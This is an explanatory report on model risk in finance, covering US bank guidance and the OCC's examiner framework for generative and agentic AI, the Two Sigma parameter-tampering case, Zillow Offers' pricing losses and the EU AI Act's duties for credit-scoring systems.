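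### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The third change matters more as banks give AI larger tasks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) summarises a report in which the OCC expected that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". The OCC report also lists unexplained output, data poisoning and unsettled validation methods among the problems.

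If the personal-loan business used an LLM to read each applicant's payslips and enter the income into the default model, the guidance would cover the default model but not the LLM. The quality of the default model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, so a validator would still have good reason to test the figures that the LLM extracts. If an AI agent instead collected the documents, decided on the loan and sent the offer, the guidance might not cover any part of the decision, even though a person would have less control over it.

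Critics object that the agencies have left the hardest questions to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint about agentic AI in particular. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. In contrast, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use.

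Harker is right that the exclusion does not create a legal vacuum, because banks must still operate safely and obey lending law, whatever software they use. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for excluded systems. Their reason for the exclusion is also understandable, since detailed rules for LLMs written in 2023 would soon have become outdated. But SR 26-2 contains general principles rather than detailed rules. Stating a purpose, testing before use and comparing output with outcomes would make sense for an LLM too, and the agencies could have applied those principles without prescribing any particular test.

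A bank can do so voluntarily. For the LLM that reads payslips, staff could check a random sample of its answers against the original documents and run the same payslip several times to see whether the answer changes. They could repeat both tests whenever the supplier updates the model. Conceptual soundness would remain a weak point, since the bank cannot inspect the training data of another company's LLM.

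In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that AI had become a subject of routine bank examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own examination questions and risk tiers in September, as Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. By October, three US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

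### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. It concerns ordinary bank software, and the title uses a recent executive order's term for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

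The framework ranks systems by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people supervise them, not by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This test is better than the one in SR 26-2, which does not count software that follows fixed rules as a model, even if it can move money.

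The framework describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the choice may depend on how serious and reversible an error would be, and on how many decisions the system makes. Either kind can fail. The Penda trial showed that people often don't heed valid alerts, and a person watching thousands of loan decisions an hour may not notice the bad ones. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

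None of this binds banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against the document. Banks will probably do so anyway, because they now know what their examiners may ask.

In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles for managing models, which took effect in May 2024. They cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures such as overlays that reduce the remaining risk. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so they exclude many small banks, as the US guidance does. But the British definition of a model includes output in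 words as well as numbers, and the principles do not exclude generative AI. They also require a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework, and the regulator expects banks to assess themselves and correct any shortcomings.

US banks may eventually get something similar. When the three agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would "in the near future" ask the public for information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request is usually an early step towards new guidance. They had already asked for views on AI in the OCC's *Request for Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In June 2026 the new request was still planned, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early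 December.

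## Unauthorised changes to trading models: Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one of its employees changed numbers in 14 models without proper approval while they were trading with clients' money. At first he could make the changes with his ordinary access, and later he could ask engineers to make them for him.

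The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates Two Sigma as an investment adviser and set out its findings about the firm in an order of 16 January 2025. In its announcement that day, the SEC (2025) accused the firm of failing to deal with weaknesses that its staff had identified almost six years earlier. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Locked code and open parameters

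Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes how the firm stored its models' code and the numerical parameters it uses. The code of the live models sat in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. As the parameters grew too large for the Jar, researchers began to store them in a database called celFS, and the code in the Jar read them from there. Researchers and various other employees could read and overwrite everything in celFS.

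Suppose a model multiplies a share's latest price change by a parameter to forecast the next one. After a 4% rise, a parameter of 0.5 gives a forecast of another 2% rise, and the firm buys. If somebody changes the parameter to −0.5, the forecast becomes a 2% fall, and the firm sells. The code is identical in both cases, so someone inspecting the Jar would find nothing wrong. A machine-learning model stores most of what it learns in its parameters, so Two Sigma had protected the less important part, the code.

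In security, integrity means protection against improper changes, and confidentiality means protection against disclosure. Trading firms have reason to worry about disclosure. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) mentions a former trader at another firm whom prosecutors accused of stealing its source code. But measures against theft do little to stop an employee from overwriting a file he is allowed to open. Hospitals can have the same problem. If many staff can edit the settings file that contains an alert threshold, one of them could raise the threshold from 25 to 95 and silence most alerts without changing the model.

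### What a decorrelation parameter does

The employee changed what the SEC calls decorrelation parameters, which control how much of the overlap between different models' forecasts the firm removes. For example, two models may both have learned that shares tend to keep rising after good earnings news. If the firm simply adds their forecasts together, it will count the same evidence twice and buy more shares than that evidence justifies.

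The following illustration is simplified and does not use Two Sigma's own formula. An existing model forecasts +2 for a share, and a new model forecasts +3. Two of the new model's three points come from evidence that the existing model already uses. With d as the decorrelation parameter:

new model's contribution = 3 − (d × 2)

total forecast = 2 + new model's contribution

The last column assumes that the firm buys $10 million of the share for each point of the total.

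| Parameter d | New model's contribution | Total forecast | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | $30 million |
| 0.5 | +2 | +4 | $40 million |
| 0 | +3 | +5 | $50 million |

With the parameter at zero, the firm buys two-thirds more than it meant to. The extra $20 million of shares gains $2 million if the price rises by 10% and loses $2 million if it falls by 10%. This kind of tampering can therefore produce a gain in one account and a loss in another.

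Setting the parameter to zero also makes the new model look better than it is. Suppose that, over many shares, the existing model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 2, the new evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. Their variances (the squares of these numbers) are 4 and 1, which add up to 5. With the parameter at 1, the new model explains one-fifth of the price movement that the two models can jointly predict, but with the parameter at zero it seems to explain all of that movement, because it repeats the existing model's forecasts. A test of the new model's accuracy on its own would show an improvement, and the fault would appear only when somebody added the two models' forecasts together or compared them.

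### Four years from warning to discovery

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Employees recognise the weakness and alert senior management |
| November 2021 | The modeller begins changing live models |
| January 2022 | A senior engineer writes that it is "dangerous" to allow such open access |
| May 2022 | Another employee accidentally overwrites the parameters of several models |
| June 2022 | The firm limits write access to certain engineers and requires written requests |
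| August 2023 | The firm starts monitoring celFS and discovers the changes |

After the warnings in 2019, several people and groups, including one of the firm's founders, proposed solutions but could not agree on one. Researchers relied on parameters in the open database, celFS, to remove overlap between models, and the SEC accepted that this was important to the firm. Restricting access to the database would have slowed legitimate work, which may help explain why nobody settled the matter for more than three years.

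The 2022 accident did little damage because staff restored the parameters before the market opened. But it showed that one person could alter several live models by mistake, and Two Sigma restricted access within weeks. By then the deliberate changes had been going on for about six months. The firm would probably have found the deliberate changes if it had compared the contents of celFS with the approved parameters when it restricted access. The tampering continued for another 14 months.

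### Why the approval process did not bind

Two Sigma approved models before it used them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the modeller changed his models after the firm had approved and released them. Nothing tied the parameters in celFS to the version that the reviewers had seen, so the firm could trade using a model it had not approved.

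Under the ticket system introduced in June 2022, researchers had to request changes in writing, and an engineer with write access carried them out. This could prevent another accidental overwrite and left a record, but the researcher who wanted a change still decided whether it was made. The SEC found that the modeller used this route too, knowing that his requests "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". Engineers may have carried them out because he had built the model, but a second modeller is needed to judge whether a decorrelation parameter should be lower.

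Prosecutors allege that the modeller also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, so the approval itself may have been based on bad evidence. An applicant's own tests can mislead even careful reviewers, so reviewers need to run the model themselves on data the applicant did not choose.

The modeller also had a strong financial motive, if the allegations are true. By his own account, reported by ThinkAdvisor, the firm paid him $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021. For 2022, the first full year of the changes, he received about $23 million. A firm that ties pay to model performance should assume that some employees will be tempted to adjust how that performance is measured.

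Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, may bear some of the blame. In March 2023 the firm disclosed that a dispute between them was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects. The dispute could explain the failure to agree on a fix, though the disclosure doesn't prove that it does. Both men gave up day-to-day management in 2024, but Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute* shows that they were still in dispute in October 2026.

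### Gains for some clients and losses for others

The changes led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some funds and accounts earned over $400 million more than they should have, and others earned about $165 million less. Overall, clients were more than $235 million better off, so anyone who watched only total profits would have had little reason to investigate.

An adviser cannot offset one client's loss with another client's gain, because it owes a duty to each client. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the gains went partly to funds in which the firm's own employees invest. That would have made it especially awkward to leave the other clients with their losses.

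To calculate such a repayment, a firm has to estimate what each account would have earned with the approved parameters. It can do this reliably only if it has kept the old parameters and a dated record of every change.

Two Sigma also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, split equally between its two advisory companies. A spokesperson told Global Trading that the firm had reported the problem itself in 2023, promptly compensated the clients who lost money and improved its policies and oversight. The penalty covers a breach of the whistleblower protection rule as well as the security failures. Between 2019 and 2024, the firm required departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. The SEC said that this discouraged people from coming forward because they risked losing money the firm owed them after they left. The rule mattered to clients because many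 employees knew for years about a weakness that had not been fixed.

### Which control would have stopped each step

The tampering involved several steps, and a different control was missing at each one.

| Step | Control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller overwrites parameters himself | Write access for a few engineers only | Changes that those engineers make at his request |
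| He files a ticket and an engineer carries it out | Approval by a modeller who gains nothing from the change | A reviewer who approves without looking |
| The altered model trades | An automatic check that the parameters match the approved ones | Bad parameters that somebody has approved |
| The change goes unnoticed for months | Regular comparison of live and approved behaviour | Faults that the approved model already had |

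Two Sigma introduced the first of these controls in June 2022, and the modeller simply moved on to tickets.

The automatic check can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to construct an altered file with the same hash as the original.

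1. When reviewers approve a model, a program calculates the hash of its parameters.
2. The engineering team stores the hash in the Jar, where researchers cannot change it.
3. Before the model trades, the system calculates the hash of the parameters now in celFS.
4. If the two hashes differ, the model does not trade until somebody has found out why.

This would have solved the storage problem that created the weakness. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, so the Jar had room for the hashes but not for the parameters. Researchers could have kept using celFS for experiments.

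A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since its approval. If the ticket system had automatically stored a new hash after every request, the check would also have accepted the modeller's changes. The check therefore depends on independent approval. Without the check, anyone with write access can bypass that approval, as Two Sigma discovered.

Models that retrain themselves need different controls, because their parameters are supposed to change. A firm can approve the retraining program and set limits on its results in advance, much as the FDA lets makers of medical AI plan their updates. The firm can still keep any parameter that controls the model's influence on trades, such as the decorrelation parameter, in a separate file with a fixed hash.

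The last safeguard is to compare the models' behaviour. The firm keeps a copy of the approved model, gives it the same data as the live one and investigates any difference between their forecasts. In the illustration, the approved model would contribute +1 and the live one +3. The firm could also measure the correlation between a model's contributions and those of the existing model. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, this would be 0 at a parameter of 1, about 0.71 at 0.5 and about 0.89 at zero. Even a half-way change would be obvious after a few days of forecasts for many shares. Profits would reveal a change much more slowly, because they depend heavily on luck and the altered models sometimes made more money than planned.

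None of these controls requires new technology. The changes went undetected for a long time because the firm was not monitoring the database, and it found them as soon as it began to do so.

### A security requirement from fiduciary duty

The SEC relied on the fiduciary duty that advisers have under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, since no rule specified who should have write access to a parameter database. This duty requires an adviser to act in its clients' interest and take reasonable care in doing so. In the SEC's view, Two Sigma breached it by failing to reasonably address weaknesses that it knew about and that could harm clients' returns. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate written policies and failed to supervise the modeller.

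The SEC did not accuse the firm of intending to harm anyone, but negligence can be enough for a breach of this kind. The 2019 warnings were therefore important evidence that managers knew of the problem and had plenty of time to fix it. A firm would still need written policies and proper supervision even if it discouraged staff from writing down their concerns, as this case might tempt some firms to do.

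A broad duty covers technology that nobody had imagined in 1940, but a firm may learn exactly what the duty requires only after something has gone wrong. Bank guidance describes validation and monitoring in advance, though it is not enforceable. The Two Sigma order shows advisers more concretely that they should restrict access to live parameters, review changes to them, and act on warnings within months. The case was settled, however, so no court has tested the SEC's reasoning.

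It is also unclear how often the SEC will bring such cases now. It issued the order four days before a change of president. Later in 2025, under new leadership, it dropped some cases that alleged weak controls but not fraud. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) describes one against an adviser whose written policies had allegedly failed to guard against misuse of inside information. *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (Fischman, Reisner and Carey, 2026) reports a general slowdown and a focus on "bread-and-butter" cases.

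Advisers' fiduciary duty has not changed. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup November 2025* (2025) notes that SEC examiners planned to focus on advisers' fiduciary standards in fiscal 2026. An adviser with a known weakness and no losses is probably less likely to face a penalty than it was in 2024. An adviser whose clients have lost $165 million may not receive the same leniency, and those clients would want their money back whatever the SEC did.

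### The cases against the modeller

The January 2025 order did not name the modeller. On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced criminal charges against him the same day.

The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Wu told the firm his models were producing unique forecasts, although his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other models. It is asking the court to make him give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for an investment adviser. The criminal indictment accuses him of money laundering as well as securities and wire fraud, and he could get up to 20 years in prison on each charge. Prosecutors are also seeking his Manhattan apartment. They allege that when the firm discovered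 the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

These allegations remain unproven. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and there appears to have been no arrest or ruling in either case by early December 2026.

In December 2023, Wu asked a New York court to make Two Sigma reveal which employees had spoken about him to investors and journalists. In that request, he said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, that no policy covered his changes, and that any losses resulted from the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. The court closed that case in March 2024.

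The SEC also concluded that the firm lacked proper policies, which supports part of this defence. But weak controls do not rule out fraud, which depends on whether Wu deceived his employer about what his models did. If prosecutors can prove that he altered parameters again to hide the earlier changes, it will be hard to argue that he thought those changes were routine. A clear written rule and a record of approvals would have made his intentions easier to judge and protected any researcher who changed a parameter in good faith.

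## Buying homes on a price forecast: Zillow Offers

From 2018 to 2021, Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, bought thousands of homes through a programme called Zillow Offers. The prices it paid depended on a forecast of each home's resale value. Zillow needed months to sell a house, whereas a trading firm can usually sell a share within seconds if its model turns out to be wrong. Zillow Offers lost about $880 million in 2021, according to The Real Deal (2022).

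### From forecast to offer

Zillow bought homes from their owners for cash, renovated them and put them back on the market. The owners got a quick sale, and Zillow bore the loss if a home resold for less than it had expected.

Suppose Zillow buys a home for $400,000, expecting to spend $25,000 on renovation, interest and selling costs and to sell it for $430,000 in six months. Its expected profit is $5,000. If the home sells for $410,000 instead, less than 5% below the forecast, Zillow loses $15,000.

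Few valuation models are that precise. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the accuracy of the Zestimate, the company's public estimate of a home's current value. The median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale, where the asking price is a strong clue, and 7.26% for other homes, or about $29,000 on a $400,000 home. According to Zillow, most of the homes it bought were unlisted (Fortune, 2022). Pricing analysts also contributed to the offers, which should have reduced the error. But an offer depends on the home's price several months later, which is harder to estimate than its current price.

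### The third quarter of 2021

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it had paid more for the homes it bought that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

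The company closed the programme the same day and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that further growth would make earnings too volatile. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast more than six months ahead.

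Falling prices were not the cause. Input reports that American home prices rose by an average of 17.5% between late 2020 and late 2021.

### A market that changed speed

On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said the housing market had frozen in the pandemic and then risen at an unprecedented rate. This is a form of drift, since the same home with the same recent sales nearby could sell for a very different price six months later. A stability index like the one banks use could miss this kind of change.

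A slowdown in price growth is enough to cause a loss. If prices grow at 17.5% a year, a $400,000 home will be worth about $434,000 after six months. If growth slows to 5% a year just after the purchase, it will be worth about $410,000. The home has gained value, but $24,000 less than forecast. For comparison, The Real Deal reports that Zillow lost an average of about $25,000 on each home it sold, before interest.

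A company that buys homes on price forecasts buys more of them when its forecasts are too high than when they are too low, because owners refuse low offers. The two kinds of error therefore do not cancel out. Shareholders allege that Zillow missed its purchase targets in the first half of 2021 because its algorithms underestimated price growth, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Within months the company was buying thousands of homes at prices it soon judged too high.

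### Owners accept the offers that are too high

A company can overpay for homes even if its pricing model is right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. Its average error is zero. If the company offers those amounts, only the second owner accepts, and the company overpays by 5%. Testing the model on all homes would not reveal this problem, because it affects only the homes the company buys.

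Competition increases the risk of overpaying, because an owner with several offers tends to choose the buyer who has overestimated the home's value the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions in the review, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit. When language models bid against each other in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winner's average loss more than doubled as the number of bidders rose from four to seven.

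A home-buying company can still make money if owners accept a lower price in return for a quick sale. In the table below, every owner accepts any offer that is no more than 5% below the home's true value. The model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the company offers the model's estimate minus a fixed margin. The last two columns give the average price the company pays, before costs.

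| Margin | Errors with a standard deviation of 5% | Errors with a standard deviation of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% above true value | 5.1% above |
| 5% | 1.0% below | 3.0% above |
| 10% | 2.4% below | 1.4% above |

With the smaller errors, a 5% margin lets the company buy slightly below true value. If the market becomes harder to predict and the errors double, the company overpays by 3% with the same margin, even though the model is still right on average. The company would then need a margin of about 16% to break even, and only about one owner in eight would accept its offer.

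Zillow seems to have had this kind of problem. The federal appeals ruling *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (9th Cir. 2025) quotes Zillow's explanation that its algorithm's "observed error rate" was "far more volatile" than the company had expected.

### Why buying more homes did not spread the risk

Errors that affect one home at a time, such as missing a leak, largely cancel out over thousands of purchases. If such errors have a standard deviation of 5%, the average over 10,000 homes will typically be off by about 0.05%. But a forecast that misjudges the whole market is wrong about every home in the same direction. At $400,000 a home, a shared error of 5% costs $2 million on 100 homes and $194 million on the 9,680 that Zillow bought in one quarter. The company was aiming to buy 5,000 homes a month.

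Zillow's purchases may also have affected the prices it was trying to forecast. Fortune suggests that its high offers helped push up market prices, though Zillow disputes that it was competing with ordinary buyers. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a mathematical model of a feedback loop in which people rely too much on machine-made valuations and sale prices move away from the homes' true values. When an algorithm is later trained on those sales, they will appear to confirm its errors.

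### The alleged overlays

Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that its staff also raised offers above the algorithm's price to win more homes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the Western District of Washington order that let them sue as a group, summarises their account. They say Zillow was falling behind its rivals and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. They say purchasing managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price, purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.

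The shareholders also allege that Zillow cut the scope of renovations and contractors' pay. Many contractors then took less work or none, and unfinished homes piled up. That would have increased the company's exposure to drift, because each home took longer to sell.

An overlay of 7% on a $400,000 home is $28,000, which is more than the average loss per home. The overlays could therefore account for the whole loss if the allegation is true and the algorithm's own prices were right. But if the algorithm was underestimating price growth, as the shareholders also allege, some upward adjustment was reasonable. For example, if the algorithm's price is $400,000, staff add $28,000 and the home sells for $410,000, then the algorithm was $10,000 too low and the overlay made Zillow overpay by $18,000. Zillow could measure the algorithm's error and the overlay's effect only if it had recorded the algorithm's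 price and the overlay separately for every home.

Zillow denies fraud. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), the company argues that it did improve its models, never promised perfect price predictions, and closed the programme when new data showed the improvements were not enough. It adds that investors already knew its forecasts had sometimes been wrong. According to the Ninth Circuit, Zillow says it first revealed the manual overlays on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers.

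No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal against the class action. A judge had set the trial for September 2027 (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). On 28 October, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Insurance will cover about $48 million of that. A judge must approve the settlement, and does not appear to have done so by early December.

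### Why the losses appeared late

A home-buying company learns whether it overpaid for a home only when it sells it. Fortune describes a home that Zillow bought for $350,000 and almost immediately listed for $366,000. It sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before costs. If Zillow bought 3,000 homes a month and needed five months to renovate and sell each one, it would own 15,000 before it sold the first one.

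Early results based only on completed sales are also likely to be too favourable. Homes the company bought cheaply can sell at once for a profit, while those it overpaid for stay on the market until it cuts the price.

Asking prices give an earlier warning of overpayment. On 31 October 2021 the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid. KeyBanc had compared each home's purchase price with its asking price, both of which Zillow had in its own records. Zillow had already stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, but it had blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour. The closure came two days after the KeyBanc report.

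The pause limited the damage, but Zillow still had to complete purchases it had already agreed to, so it expected further losses. It then sold its homes quickly, including 2,000 to a single landlord. In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that homes were selling faster and on better terms than it had projected. Input puts the fourth-quarter loss at $93 million, far less than the $240–265 million forecast in November, so Zillow had misjudged its resale prices again, this time by predicting them too low.

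### Limits that could have acted sooner

A cap on purchases can limit losses even when nobody knows the forecast is wrong. If Zillow had bought no more than 1.5 homes for each one it sold, it would have bought about 4,500 homes in the third quarter instead of 9,680. At the same loss per home, the write-down would have been about $143 million instead of $304 million. Such a cap tightens automatically when renovation delays or hesitant buyers slow sales. It also slows growth when the forecasts are good, which Zillow would not have wanted while trying to catch up with its rivals.

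Zillow could also have tested its forecasts on sales kept out of training. These sales would have to come from later months, because a random sample of past sales would share the market conditions the model had learned. Homes whose owners refused an offer provide another test, since many of them later sell to somebody else. If those homes sell for more than the model forecast, while the homes Zillow bought sell for less, owners' selection of which offers to accept probably explains the difference.

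Wider margins help when forecasts become less certain. To gauge that uncertainty, a company can compare forecasts for the same home from several models, such as one trained on the past year and one on the past decade. If one forecasts $430,000 and the other $400,000, the company could base its offer on the lower figure or wait until an analyst has explained the difference. Similar forecasts can still be wrong, because both models may miss the same slowdown.

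Overlays need limits, such as a maximum size and an expiry date. An adjustment that corrects the model in a fast market leads to overpaying when the market slows, and managers with purchase targets have little reason to remove it.

### Rules for a company that is not a bank

No federal rule appears to have required Zillow to have any of these controls. The bank guidance on model risk did not apply to it. The fiduciary duty that the SEC enforced against Two Sigma did not apply either, because Zillow was buying homes for itself, not managing clients' money.

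The shareholders relied on Rule 10b-5, which prohibits companies from misleading investors, so their case concerned what Zillow said about its pricing rather than whether the pricing was sound. Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* explains that the court considered statements about the algorithms potentially misleading because people were allegedly overriding the algorithms' output. The rule would allow a company to use an untested model and large overlays as long as it did not mislead investors about them.

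The Sarbanes-Oxley Act came closer to regulating the model. It required Zillow's auditor to report on the company's controls over financial reporting, including those over how it valued unsold homes in its accounts. Such controls help ensure that a company correctly records losses, but only after it has bought the homes.

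## Credit scoring under the EU AI Act and US lending law

People who apply for credit have more legal protection than the homeowners Zillow made offers to, who had no right to know how it arrived at the price. Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan, a model estimates her chance of default at 17%, and the lender refuses because its limit is 10%. In the EU, she can already demand an explanation, and the AI Act will regulate how companies build, test and secure such models. US federal law focuses on the reasons the lender gives her and whether it discriminated.

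### Why credit scoring is high-risk and fraud detection is not

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). That entry does not cover models that score only companies.

The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because a score can determine whether somebody gets money, housing, electricity or a phone line, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination (*Recital 58*). The recital exempts systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services, and those that calculate how much capital banks and insurers need. The fraud exception also appears in the Act's list of high-risk uses, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes.

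There is a case for the exception, since the public wants banks to look for fraud and too much openness would help fraudsters. But fraud is rare, so most alerts from a fraud model can be false, and an honest applicant it flags may still lose the loan without the protection of the high-risk duties.

A lender cannot avoid those duties by having an employee approve each decision. According to datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. By contrast,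 under the US rules for clinical software, a doctor's ability to check the output can help exempt a product from FDA review.

### Duties before release

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the Act with the 2026 changes marked.

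The provider must start with risk management, which means identifying and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, throughout the system's life. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, which Utah did not require of Doctronic. For example, the loan model's provider could decide not to release any version whose predicted defaults differ from actual defaults by more than a tenth in any age group.

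The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Data on German homeowners could fail this test if a lender wanted to use the model for young tenants in Portugal. The provider must also look for biases, which may require data on ethnicity or health that EU privacy law normally protects. An amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

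The system must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months would be too short for a loan model, because many borrowers default later than that, and the lender could no longer see why it had accepted them.

The provider must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not explicitly require the deployer to measure how often these people catch the model's errors, although the mammogram experiment and the Penda trial show that oversight can fail even when trained people have full authority to decide.

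Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. The provider checks its own compliance with the Act and doesn't need an outside body's approval before the system goes into use.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is short and general. The middle column below shows how a provider could comply for the loan model.

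| Requirement | Possible measure | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions for use | State the AUROC and calibration, and which applicants the test covered | Which measures to use and the minimum result |
| As much resilience as possible to errors and faults | Send an application to a person if the income is missing or 100 times too high | How much performance may fall |
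| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Accept a few applicants just above the risk limit to see whether they repay | How much bias may remain |
| Resilience to attacks by outsiders | Look for fake borrowers in the training data, and test whether trivial changes to an application reverse the result | Which attacks to test and how many may succeed |

A feedback loop can form if a lender retrains its model only on the applicants it accepted. The model may then keep repeating an early mistake about a group it rarely approves.

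Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum AUROC. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in technical standards. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, a provider can declare a mediocre accuracy, call it appropriate, and leave the authorities to argue otherwise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions themselves, and standards may not resolve all of them.

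The explicit duty to resist attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties". An employee who changes parameters through ordinary access, as at Two Sigma, does not clearly fit that description. A supervisor could still argue that a database open to so many staff fails the article's general requirement for an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

### Duties after release

The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. Monitoring the loan model should include regularly comparing predicted and actual defaults, since a stability index can miss a change in how borrowers behave.

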